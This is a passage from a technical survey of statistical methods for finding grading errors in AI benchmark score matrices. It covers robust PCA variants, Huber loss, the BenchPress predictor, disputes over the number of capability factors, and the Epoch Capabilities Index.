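4. The errors have continuous densities (equally so across cells), and at zero every density exceeds some fixed positive number.
5. L is incoherent, so its factors spread over many rows and columns.
6. No cell of L is larger than α in absolute value.
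7. N and T grow at the same rate.

The third and fourth assumptions replace sparsity. The average absolute error is smallest when the estimate equals the median, so the errors need a median of zero. If the estimate for a cell is off by a small amount x, the average absolute error rises by about f(0)x², where f(0) is the density of the error at zero. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, f(0) is 0.08, and being off by 2 points raises the average absolute error by about 0.3. If the error is always +10 or −10, f(0) is zero. A correct score of 60 then appears as 50 or 70, and every estimate from 50 to 70 has the same average absolute error, so minimizing that error doesn't single out 60.

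Scores on a benchmark of 100 right-or-wrong questions move in steps of one point, so they have no density. A density is still a good approximation as long as the argument doesn't depend on errors much smaller than one point.

Because the error distributions can differ, one matrix can include both a 100-question benchmark and a 5,000-question benchmark. The incoherence assumption is also slightly weaker than the one for PCP, because it includes only the separate limits for rows and columns and omits the third inequality, which Chen found hard to interpret.

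A 0 to 100 scoring scale supplies the cap α. If an error has median zero, the matching cell of L is the median of the scores the model could have received, which must lie between 0 and 100. So α = 100 is always safe. Subtracting 50 from every score lowers α to 50 but may raise the rank of L by one.

### How the proof gets by without sparsity

The proof splits the error matrix Z into D + S, where every entry of D is small and some entries of S are exactly zero. For a small probability δ, each cell is given an interval around zero that contains its error with probability δ and leaves equal probability on either side. Errors inside the interval go into D, and the rest go into S. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 points and δ is 0.1, the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.63 points, so D holds about a tenth of the errors and S holds the rest. The split is used only in the proof,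 so BPCP users don't have to find it.

S is now zero in a share δ of its cells, chosen at random. Each other entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its distribution, because every median is zero. The dual certificate depends only on the signs and positions of these entries, so their sizes can be anything and the theorem needs no condition on the tails.

The interval is about δ/f(0) wide, so the average absolute entry of D, counting zeros, is only about δ²/(4f(0)). In the example this is 0.03 points, and halving δ divides it by four.

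The next step is to build a certificate W for S. W must be at right angles to the factors, and UVᵀ + W must be very close to λ times the sign of the error in every cell where S is non-zero. If S had no zeros, the signs would determine W completely, and W would almost never be at right angles to the factors. The cells of D provide the freedom needed to meet both conditions. Ganesh and colleagues showed how to build such a matrix for any fixed δ, and Bai and Feng adapt their construction so that δ can shrink as the matrix grows.

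W has two parts. The first cancels UVᵀ in the cells of S using only the cells of D. The proof divides the cells of D at random into four overlapping batches, and each batch removes most of what the previous batches left. The second part supplies the signs. It is the smallest matrix that has the required values in the cells of S and is orthogonal to the factors.

These two parts limit how fast δ can shrink. With a few evenly spread factors, and leaving out constants, the cancelling part has entries of about 1/(Nδ) in the cells of D, and these must stay below λ. The largest singular value of the part with the signs is about λ√(N/δ), which must stay below 1. So λ must lie between 1/(Nδ) and √(δ/N), which is possible only if δ is at least about N^(−1/3). In general, Bai and Feng take δ proportional to μr/N^(1/3) and λ proportional to μ^(1/3)/N^(2/3), where r is the rank and μ the incoherence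 parameter.

The certificate then bounds the estimation error H, the estimated L minus the true one. The true L satisfies the cap, so BPCP could have chosen it, and the estimate must cost no more. The certificate shows that moving away from the truth raises the cost, apart from a saving that D limits. The result is

(1/λ)‖H⊥‖∗ + ‖H_D‖₁ ≤ 8‖D‖₁.

H⊥ is the part of H orthogonal to the true factors, and H_D is the part in the cells of D. No cell of H can exceed 2α, because the true and estimated scores both lie within the cap. The sum of the squared errors in the cells of D is therefore at most 2α times the sum of the absolute errors there, and so at most 16α‖D‖₁.

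That covers only a share δ of the matrix. Incoherence extends it to the rest, because an error that follows the pattern of well-spread factors must show up in a random sample of cells in proportion to the sample's size. The squared error over the whole matrix is therefore at most a constant times 1/δ of the squared error in the sample. Since ‖D‖₁ is about NTδ², the mean squared error comes to about αδ, plus a similar term from H⊥. The theorem's final bound is

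mean squared error ≤ C · max(αμr, μ^(11/3)r³) / N^(1/3)

with a probability that approaches 1 as the matrix grows. C is an unspecified constant.

This is a much weaker guarantee than exact recovery. Halving the bound requires eight times as many models and eight times as many benchmarks. The permitted rank grows more slowly than N^(1/9), whereas for PCP it grows almost in proportion to N. The proof also requires μ to be larger than log N, so perfectly even factors do not benefit from having μ = 1. On a benchmark of 100 questions, δ cannot really go to zero, because a one-point step contains about 8% of the errors.

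The theorem's main limitation for finding grading errors is that it concerns only the average squared error across all cells. In a 500-by-500 matrix, an error of 100 points in one cell of the estimated L adds only 0.04 to that average. Bai and Feng leave open whether the estimate converges in every cell. Until someone proves that it does, a large gap between a recorded score and its estimate could be due to an error in the estimate.

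### The simulations

Bai and Feng tested the method on N-by-N matrices, with N from 200 to 500. They made each L by multiplying two matrices of independent standard normal numbers, one N-by-r and the other r-by-N, so each cell has a variance of r. They then added standard normal or standard Cauchy errors to every cell. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated L.

| Errors | Rank | N = T = 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
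| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Gaussian | 5 | 0.254 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.108 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Cauchy | 3 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Cauchy | 5 | 0.549 | 0.368 | 0.276 | 0.215 |

At rank 3 and N = 500, the squared error is about 2% of the squared size of L with Gaussian errors and 4% with Cauchy errors. The error falls much faster with N, and grows much more slowly with rank, than the theorem's bound. A bound proportional to N^(−1/3) would fall by 26% between N = 200 and N = 500, but at rank 3 the measured error falls by 54% in the Gaussian case and 60% in the Cauchy case, nearly as fast as 1/N. The bound also contains r³, which grows 125-fold from rank 1 to rank 5, while the measured error grows five to seven times. Bai and Feng suggest that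 the bound could be improved.

They attribute the larger errors in the Cauchy rows to the Cauchy distribution's lower density at zero (0.32, against 0.40 for the Gaussian), which makes the entries of D larger. Much of the gap may come from a difference in scale, since half of all standard normal errors are smaller than 0.67 in magnitude, compared with 1 for standard Cauchy errors. If we rescale both so that half the errors are smaller than 3.4 points, the root-mean-square error at rank 3 and N = 500 is 1.24 points for Gaussian errors and 1.17 for Cauchy errors. This comparison is imperfect because rescaling also changes the size of L, but it suggests that BPCP's accuracy depends on the typical size of the errors and hardly at all on their tails.

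Most of the remaining inaccuracy seems to come from the nuclear norm. Lowering a singular value of L by s reduces the nuclear norm by s and adds about λf(0)s² to the error term, so BPCP makes each singular value too small by about 1/(2λf(0)). With Gaussian errors and N = 500, this shortfall is about 61 out of roughly 500. Three such shortfalls contribute 3 × 61²/250,000 = 0.045 to the mean squared error. Estimating the 2,991 free parameters of a rank-3 matrix from 250,000 noisy cells by minimizing absolute error should contribute another 0.019. The total of 0.064 is close to the measured 0.062. If this is right, using BPCP to find the factors and then refitting their sizes without the nuclear norm could remove most of the error.

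The simulations used λ = 0.7(log N/N²)^(1/3), which is 0.020 for N = 500, less than half the standard 1/√N. Bai and Feng solved the problem without the cap and then checked that the solution satisfied it. In practice, BPCP was therefore the PCP algorithm of the previous section with a smaller λ, so existing PCP code can run it.

In another experiment, Bai and Feng turned a photograph of four coins into a column of 74,536 pixels, made 200 copies and added separate noise to each. BPCP recovered the coins from both kinds of noise, with a slightly darker background in the Cauchy case. This is an easy test, because the median of each pixel over the 200 copies would also recover the picture. Neither experiment compared BPCP with another method or tested skewed errors, errors shared within a column or missing cells.

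### Absolute error with a fixed rank

Bai and Feng describe their theorem as the first consistency result for continuous errors with potentially fat tails. That claim holds at most for decomposing a complete matrix, because *Robust Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (Elsener and van de Geer, 2016) had already derived error bounds for matrix completion. Those bounds apply to a nuclear-norm penalty combined with either absolute error or Huber loss, a compromise between squared and absolute error. According to *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust Low-rank Matrix and Tensor Estimation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023), they hold as long as the errors have a non-zero density near zero. For a complete N-by-N matrix, they imply a mean squared error proportional to 1/N, which is closer to the simulations above. The cube root in the BPCP theorem is therefore probably an artifact of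 the proof.

Shen and colleagues fix the rank in advance instead of using the nuclear norm, and search among matrices of that rank for the one with the smallest total absolute error. From a starting estimate, the algorithm repeatedly takes a step that lowers the total, then uses a singular value decomposition to cut the result back to the chosen rank. The steps get shorter at a constant rate until the estimate's distance from the truth is about the size of a typical error. After that, a constant step works best, because although the total absolute error has a kink at every data point, the random errors smooth the kinks into the curve f(0)x² near the truth. Earlier algorithms kept shortening their steps, and their error stayed about the size of the noise however much data they had.

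The method needs the correct rank, a good starting point and errors for which the average of |error|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε above zero, which is slightly stronger than having a finite mean. *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023), a companion paper by the same team, explains that under this condition x times the probability of an error above x goes to zero as x grows. For standard Cauchy errors that product tends to 1/π, so the theorem does not cover them. This exclusion does not matter for scores between 0 and 100.

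A more serious obstacle is that the theorems assume each observation is a weighted sum of all the cells of L, with random Gaussian weights, whereas each entry in a score matrix is an observation of a single cell. Shen and Xia (2023), in *Quantile and pseudo-Huber Tensor Decomposition*, say that these regression results do not carry over, and prove new ones for data observed cell by cell. Their model has a low-rank part, heavy-tailed noise in every cell and a few arbitrary corruptions, which is the Y = L + S + N of the first section. If a share κ of each row and column is corrupt, the corruption adds a term proportional to κ² to the mean squared error. Earlier bounds had κ instead, so for 1% corruption the new term is 100 times smaller. Shen and Xia also prove that no method can improve on κ².

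This guarantee requires more assumptions. All the noise must come from one distribution, which rules out mixing short and long benchmarks, and that distribution must have a finite moment of slightly higher order than the variance. L must be incoherent, and the user must know its rank and have a good starting point. Even with a single, perfectly even factor, the theorem's constants permit at most one corrupt cell in 13,068 in any row or column. As with the constants for PCP, this limit probably reflects the proof more than the method.

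Shen and Xia also applied absolute error to monthly crude oil trade among about 50 countries. With squared error, big exporters such as Saudi Arabia, Canada and Russia dominated the factors, and the other countries all fell into one cluster. With absolute error, the other countries spread out, and months of the same year grouped together. However, the large exports were real, and a model's isolated strengths in a score matrix may be real too.

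### Huber loss

Huber loss is half the squared error up to a threshold h, and beyond that it grows in a straight line, as h|x| − h²/2. It suits score matrices because it corresponds to separate terms for sampling errors and grading errors. For a total error x in one cell, choose the grading error s that minimises

½(x − s)² + h|s|.

If |x| is at most h, the best s is zero. Otherwise, the best s is x moved towards zero by h. In both cases, the minimum equals the Huber loss. So minimising Huber loss plus a nuclear-norm penalty also yields an error component with exact zeros, even though every recorded score is slightly wrong. BPCP does not yield such a component, because its residuals mix both kinds of error.

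Wong and Lee (2015), in *Matrix Completion with Noisy Entries and Outliers*, propose this combination and mention the usual threshold in robust statistics, 1.345 times the standard deviation of the noise. If sampling error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold is 6.7 points. This threshold retains 95% of the efficiency of squared error if the errors are Gaussian, while absolute error retains 64%. A 40-point grading error then adds 246 to the loss instead of 800.

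The theorems for Huber loss weaken some of the assumptions behind BPCP and strengthen others. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines Huber loss with a nuclear-norm penalty and a cap α on the absolute values of the cells of L. Its guarantee doesn't require L to be incoherent, or the errors to have finite moments or a density at zero. If a share q of the errors is smaller than ζ in absolute value, the mean squared error for an n-by-n matrix of rank r is at most a constant times (r/n)(ζ + α)²/q². The paper also proves that no method can work if q is below a constant times √(r/n). With one factor, 100 models and 100 benchmarks, √(r/n) is 10%.

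Even without assuming incoherence, the method may miss a capability that only one model has and only one benchmark measures, but a single cell adds little to the average error. D'Orsi and colleagues show that without incoherence the error must depend on the largest cell of L, which is why α appears in the bound.

In exchange, the errors must be symmetric about zero, which is stricter than requiring a median of zero. Wang and Fan (2022), in *Robust Matrix Completion with Heavy-tailed Noise*, allow skewed errors but require a mean of zero and a finite variance. They fix the rank and fit by gradient descent, and their theorem covers matrices with cells missing at random. The choice between mean and median matters when grading fails in one direction. Suppose 5% of scores lose 40 points to an extraction failure, and the other errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 points. The mean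 error is −2 points, but the median error is −0.3.

| | Loss and rank | Main conditions on the errors | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and Feng | Absolute, nuclear norm | Independent, median zero, positive density at zero | N^(−1/3) |
| Shen and Xia | Absolute, fixed rank | Independent, same distribution, median zero, slightly more than finite variance | 1/N, plus κ² for corruption |
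| D'Orsi and colleagues | Huber, nuclear norm | Independent, symmetric | 1/N |
| Wang and Fan | Huber, fixed rank | Independent, mean zero, finite variance | 1/N |

The last column is for a complete N-by-N matrix with a few evenly spread factors, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

In theory, the methods with Huber loss converge faster than BPCP, but their theorems use thresholds that are too high for benchmark scores. D'Orsi and colleagues set h to ζ + α. Wang and Fan set it to a large constant times the sum of the largest cell of L and a term that grows with the noise. If the scores are uncentred and the largest correct score is near 100, both thresholds are around 100 points or more. A recorded score is rarely that far from its estimate, so Huber loss stays in its squared part and the method is in effect ordinary least squares. Centring the columns helps. If no cell of L is then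 more than 30 points from zero, the threshold of D'Orsi and colleagues falls to about 35, which a 40-point error just exceeds. The usual threshold of 6.7 points would resist grading errors much better, but these theorems do not cover it.

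## The case for ordinary principal components and matrix completion

Robust methods are worth the trouble only if ordinary least squares fails badly on real scores. The best evidence that it doesn't is BenchPress, a program by Zeng and Papailiopoulos that predicts a model's unpublished benchmark scores. It fits a low-rank pattern by squared error and has no separate component for grading errors, yet half of its predictions are within 4.6 points of the recorded score.

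### The BenchPress matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected the scores in their developers' announcements, system cards and technical reports. Because these documents usually compare a new model with its competitors, the two then checked the competitors' documents, and repeated this until they found no new models. They filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards. When sources disagreed, they kept the score from the source ranked highest on a fixed list, which runs from release announcements down to leaderboards. For example, they recorded GPT-5.2's score on the mathematics contest AIME 2025 as the 100% in OpenAI's announcement rather than the 99% in a model card.

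In May 2026 the collection had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 7.6% of cells. Near-duplicates were merged, because a model's score at one level of reasoning effort would almost reveal its score at another. Models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8 were then dropped, which left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores. These cut-offs are a judgement call, but they matter little, since the median error stayed between 3.8 and 4.9 points for every cut-off tried.

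The matrix combines scores obtained with different prompts, judges and grading software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that changing the grading software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. They kept these differences because requiring a single standard would have excluded too many scores.

### Two tests that point to rank 2

In one test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them at different ranks with Soft-Impute, a standard method of matrix completion. Soft-Impute starts with guesses for the missing scores, finds the closest matrix of a chosen rank, and replaces the guesses with that matrix's values. It repeats the last two steps until the values stop changing. The median percentage error was lowest at rank 2, for both raw scores and logits.

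One test checked whether the method was only copying scores from a model's close relatives. The 17 newest models were removed, and each was predicted from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best for logits, while for raw scores ranks 1 to 3 did about equally well.

Choosing the number of factors by held-out error, meaning error on hidden scores, gives the number that the data can support, which may be smaller than the true number. A third factor would raise the number of free parameters from 430 to 642, with only 2,604 scores to estimate them from, so adding a weak but real factor can make predictions worse. Using the median error can also make the chosen number too small, because a factor that affects a tenth of the scores hardly changes the median, however much it improves the predictions for that tenth.

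The other test took blocks of the matrix with no missing cells and applied PCA to each.

| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by first component | By first two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look because small tables have few components. With four benchmarks, the first two components explain at least half of the variance whatever the scores are, and a table of six models has at most five components after centring.

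### How BenchPress predicts a score

BenchPress converts percentages to logits, because models bunch together near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. It then gives each benchmark a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction for model i on benchmark j is

x̂ᵢⱼ = x̄ + (x̄ᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ⱼ − x̄) + uᵢ·vⱼ

Here x̄ is the average of all known scores, x̄ᵢ the model's average and x̄ⱼ the benchmark's average. The last term is a correction from two factors: uᵢ holds two numbers for the model, vⱼ holds two for the benchmark, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. BenchPress chooses all the u's and v's to minimise

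Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̂ᵢⱼ)² + 0.1 (Σ‖uᵢ‖² + Σ‖vⱼ‖²)

where the first sum covers only the known scores. If the v's are fixed, finding each model's u is a small regression with an exact solution, and the same is true the other way round. The method, alternating least squares, switches between the two until the values settle. It can settle on different answers from different starting points, so BenchPress averages ten runs. A final step converts the predictions back to percentages.

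BenchPress and PCP penalise structure in the same way, because the smallest possible BenchPress penalty for any given correction matrix is 0.2 times the matrix's nuclear norm. Unlike PCP, BenchPress caps the rank of the correction, skips missing cells and uses squared rather than absolute error.

The formula also has more freedom than "rank 2" implies, because its rank can be as high as 3. Standardising has already set each benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and x̄ⱼ vanish. The model's own average and two factors remain, giving three numbers per model.

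Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed the matrix at rank 2 and decomposed the result to see what the factors measure. The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and it ranks models much as their average scores do (rank correlation 0.89). The second factor separates long-context and coding benchmarks from benchmarks of web-search agents and competition mathematics. It does not follow overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a higher value on it than GPT-5.5. The second factor may partly reflect the age of the benchmarks, because two of the five at the mathematics end are contests held in 2026, which only recent models are likely to have been tested on.

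### How good the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of seven ways to transform scores and twelve ways to predict them. The BenchPress combination had a median error of 4.63 points. Some regression methods were about as accurate, but they left 14% to 40% of the hidden cells without a prediction. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.70 points when given the scores of five similar models with all names removed. With the names visible, its error fell to 3.50, presumably because its training data included information about the models and benchmarks.

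Three results support the view that least squares is good enough. First, some of the 4.63-point median error is sampling error that no method could predict. AIME has 30 questions, and a model with a 50% chance on each would miss its expected score by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, in more than half of single runs. Second, BenchPress preserves most rankings. When two models' recorded scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, it puts them in the right order 92.1% of the time. The third result is the most relevant to grading errors. A version of BenchPress replaced each score with its rank on that benchmark, which keeps any single score from being extremely far from the rest and so removes much of the influence of large grading errors. Its median error was 4.66 points, almost the same as before. If a few bad scores were distorting the predictions for all models, this version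 should have done better, although ranks also discard useful information.

None of the twelve prediction methods minimised absolute error, so the comparison does not show how well PCP would have done. More complex predictors have no clear advantage. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on more than a million artificial matrices. The network explained more variance than kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting curves, on BenchPress data, but less on a table of scores from the knowledge test MMLU.

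Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a few benchmarks that would predict all the others. They added benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduced the median error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, which together gave a median error of 3.93 points. When they allowed only cheap benchmarks, the five were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, and the median error was 4.55 points.

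These two figures are too favourable, because they count the five known scores as perfect predictions and because the same matrix was used to choose the benchmarks and to test them. A test on 27 newly released models also counts known scores as perfect predictions. BenchPress had data only on earlier models, and its median error for a typical new model fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But for a model with 25 recorded scores, ten known scores add ten errors of zero, so the median is the third smallest of the 15 errors on hidden scores. The headline figure of 4.6 points covers only hidden scores, so it does not have this problem.

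### What a median of 4.6 points leaves out

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because their prediction errors are heavy-tailed. Medians are reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but they are insensitive to a few large misses, and grading errors are likely to be among those misses.

A median error of 4.6 points is compatible with either few or many large errors. About 9 of the 2,604 scores would be off by more than 20 points if the errors were Gaussian, and about 375 if they were Cauchy. If 26 scores (1% of the total) had grading errors of 40 points, the median would be almost the same whether BenchPress missed them by 5 points or by 50. Accuracy also varies between models, and the error is about 40 times as large for the worst-predicted model as for the best.

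*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used R², which large misses do affect. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than each benchmark's average. On an earlier BenchPress matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, five randomly chosen benchmarks predicted the others with an R² of 0.12. Six more careful ways of choosing the five gave R² values between −0.30 and 0.06, and none was significantly better than random. On a complete matrix of 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, R² was about 0.9. Smola blames the poor result on too few models having scores in common. The predictor was also simpler than BenchPress, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a median error of a few points is compatible with many bad predictions.

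### The disputed number of factors

Researchers have disagreed from the start about how many capability factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which means predicting the next piece of a text. The three explained 82% of the variance and none dominated. The team chose the number with the Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity, and described the fit as somewhat poor, as they expected with so few models. Separate factors were still plausible, because models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling.

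Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say this factor explains 85% of the variance, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 66%. The higher figure may come from an earlier paper by Ilić alone.

That earlier paper is where the 85% comes from according to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Their own data covered 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They read the three as general ability, reasoning and programming, and used them to build observational scaling laws, which predict performance from published models without training new ones. Within a family of models, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm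 of training compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is the list of a model's component values, C is its training compute, and θ and ν differ between families. A weighted sum of the components, passed through a sigmoid curve, predicts the score on a harder task. Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. The components therefore helped predict results outside the table they came from, which is better evidence for real structure than explaining a high share of the variance within it.

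Studies from 2026 still disagree about how many components to keep, and much of the disagreement comes from the rules used to count them. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. Kaiser's rule, which keeps components that explain more variance than one average benchmark, kept one. So did parallel analysis, which keeps components that explain more variance than the matching component of random data. But the first two components explain 87% of the variance, so a rule requiring 90% would keep at least three.

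Zhu also predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. On four benchmarks of professional and agent work, the factors reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, and they also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks. Two, four or five factors also beat the average on the four work benchmarks. The average did better than the factors with predictors based on decision trees, but those predictors were less accurate overall. A second factor can evidently improve predictions even when it is too weak to meet the usual rules for keeping factors. According to Zhu, another team used Kaiser's rule with a variance threshold and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

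The number of components needed also depends on the benchmarks. Smola needed two to explain 90% of the variance in MMLU's 57 subjects, six for 56 tests of text-embedding models, and eight for 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. Broader collections presumably involve more abilities. Pooling leaderboards also mixes their grading methods, so some of the eight components may reflect differences in grading rather than ability.

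The choice of models can also change the count. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models split general ability into two factors. However, the last group has only four models, and the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if their scores were unrelated across the benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

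Newer models also tend to do better on everything, which strengthens the first factor. In Krakauer, subtracting each benchmark's trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The same correction in Zhu reduced the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The correction removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time, but these results suggest that a low-rank fit looks more accurate on a matrix spanning several years than it would on models released in the same month.

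*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses votes between two models' answers. The chance that a voter prefers one model on a topic depends on the difference between the models' hidden scores for that topic. These scores form a table, or a tensor if there are further dimensions such as language. The theory assumes low rank because votes are too sparse to estimate every hidden score separately, so it provides no independent estimate of the rank.

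Choosing too few factors makes a real but specialised strength look like a grading error, while choosing too many can make a grading error look like a capability.

### One bad row or column

The main objection to least squares is that one corrupted row or column can produce its own factor. Suppose the correct scores on every benchmark have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, and faulty extraction code gives one average model a score of 0 on 20 of the 133 benchmarks. Those scores are four standard deviations too low, or about nine in logits if the software replaces 0% with 0.5% to avoid an infinite value. In a complete matrix of 84 models scored in logits, this one model would account for about half of the variance on each of the 20 benchmarks and 7% of the variance in the whole matrix. That is close to the 6.6% explained by the second component in Krakauer's five-benchmark table.

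Correct scores can have a similar effect in a small table. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the same table rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer attributes to the model's unusual mix of strengths.

Defenders of least squares can correctly reply that held-out prediction exposes a false factor when the fault is confined to one model or one benchmark. Predicting a hidden score from a factor requires estimates of how much of the factor the model has and how strongly the benchmark responds to it. If the fault affects only one model, hiding its score on a benchmark also removes the only evidence that the benchmark responds to the factor. The extra factor then doesn't help predict the hidden score, so a rank test gives no reason to keep it. The same is true if the fault affects many models on only one benchmark. The wrong scores still produce large prediction errors, but finding them requires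 listing the largest errors, because the median error won't reveal them.

### Faults that several benchmarks share

The reply fails if the same fault affects several models on several benchmarks. Suppose ten models take ten benchmarks and every correct score is 60. Five of the benchmarks share extraction code that misreads the answers of five models and lowers their scores to 20. The recorded matrix then has rank 2. The table shows the results of hiding one of the 25 wrong scores and predicting it from the other 99 cells by least squares, without centring or a penalty.

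| | Prediction | Distance from recorded score (20) | Distance from correct score (60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank 1 | 37.7 | 17.7 | 22.3 |
| Rank 2 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

A rank-2 fit predicts the wrong score perfectly, because the model's other scores and the benchmark's other scores have the same fault. It also predicts each of the 100 cells perfectly when we hide them one at a time. If we chose the rank by held-out prediction, we would therefore select rank 2 and treat the extraction fault as a second capability, even though rank 2 moves the prediction further from the correct score. Without noise, a fault shared by two models on two benchmarks is enough to cause this error.

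PCP doesn't solve the problem of shared faults either. With its usual λ of 1/√10, the objective it minimizes is 916 for the correct split but 632 when everything is in the low-rank component. Shared faults are therefore no reason to prefer PCP to least squares.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos recognise the general problem when they write that a badly made benchmark is "faithfully predicted as such". Their second factor could include some of these faults. Four of the five models with the highest values on it are Claude models, which may share a real strength or may share Anthropic's way of running and grading tests. When they predicted each model again with all other models from its developer hidden, the change in error fell just short of their significance threshold of 0.01 on one measure (p = 0.011) and well short on the other (p = 0.094). So faults that affect all of a developer's models probably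 don't drive the typical prediction, though they could still affect a minority of scores.

The same doubt applies to the extra factors in Zhu, because one organisation ran all 12 benchmarks with the same software. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and says that leaving out all four work benchmarks together would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

A better check would hide all of a model's scores that share a judge or grading program. BenchPress records both, so its data would allow this. In the ten-by-ten example, hiding a misread model's five wrong scores leaves five scores of 60, the same as a correctly graded model's. The method can then no longer predict the hidden scores of 20, and its large errors show that something is unusual. But a real weakness confined to those five benchmarks would produce the same errors.

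## The case for logistic measurement models

PCP and ordinary least squares both treat a score as a sum of abilities times loadings, and that sum can exceed 100%. In the first invented table, a model with an ability of 1.2 would score 108% in mathematics. Logistic measurement models, which educational testers call item response models, pass the ability through an S-shaped curve, so a given gain in ability raises a score a lot in the middle of the range and very little near 0% or 100%. BenchPress roughly makes this correction by converting scores to logits before a linear fit.

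### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known logistic model of benchmark scores lies behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one number and each benchmark two:

score of model i on benchmark j = σ(αⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Cᵢ is the model's capability, Dⱼ the benchmark's difficulty and αⱼ its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores fill about a fifth of the model-by-benchmark table.

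The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the curve predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it would predict 23% and 88%. The same gap in capability therefore produces a difference of about 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and about 64 on the other benchmark.

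Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and refits all models together as new scores arrive. A model's index can therefore change even when its own scores have not, and correcting one model's grading error may shift the others slightly. The uncertainty is also considerable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, about a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Other researchers already use the index to measure gaps between models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that the typical academic evaluation tested models about 10 index points behind the best available.

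The strongest evidence for the approach comes from outside the score matrix. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while scores on single benchmarks explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

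The data support a floor and a ceiling, but they are much weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve between them. In cross-validation, a straight line clipped at 0% and 100% did as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variance against 86.4%.

### What the curve does to rank

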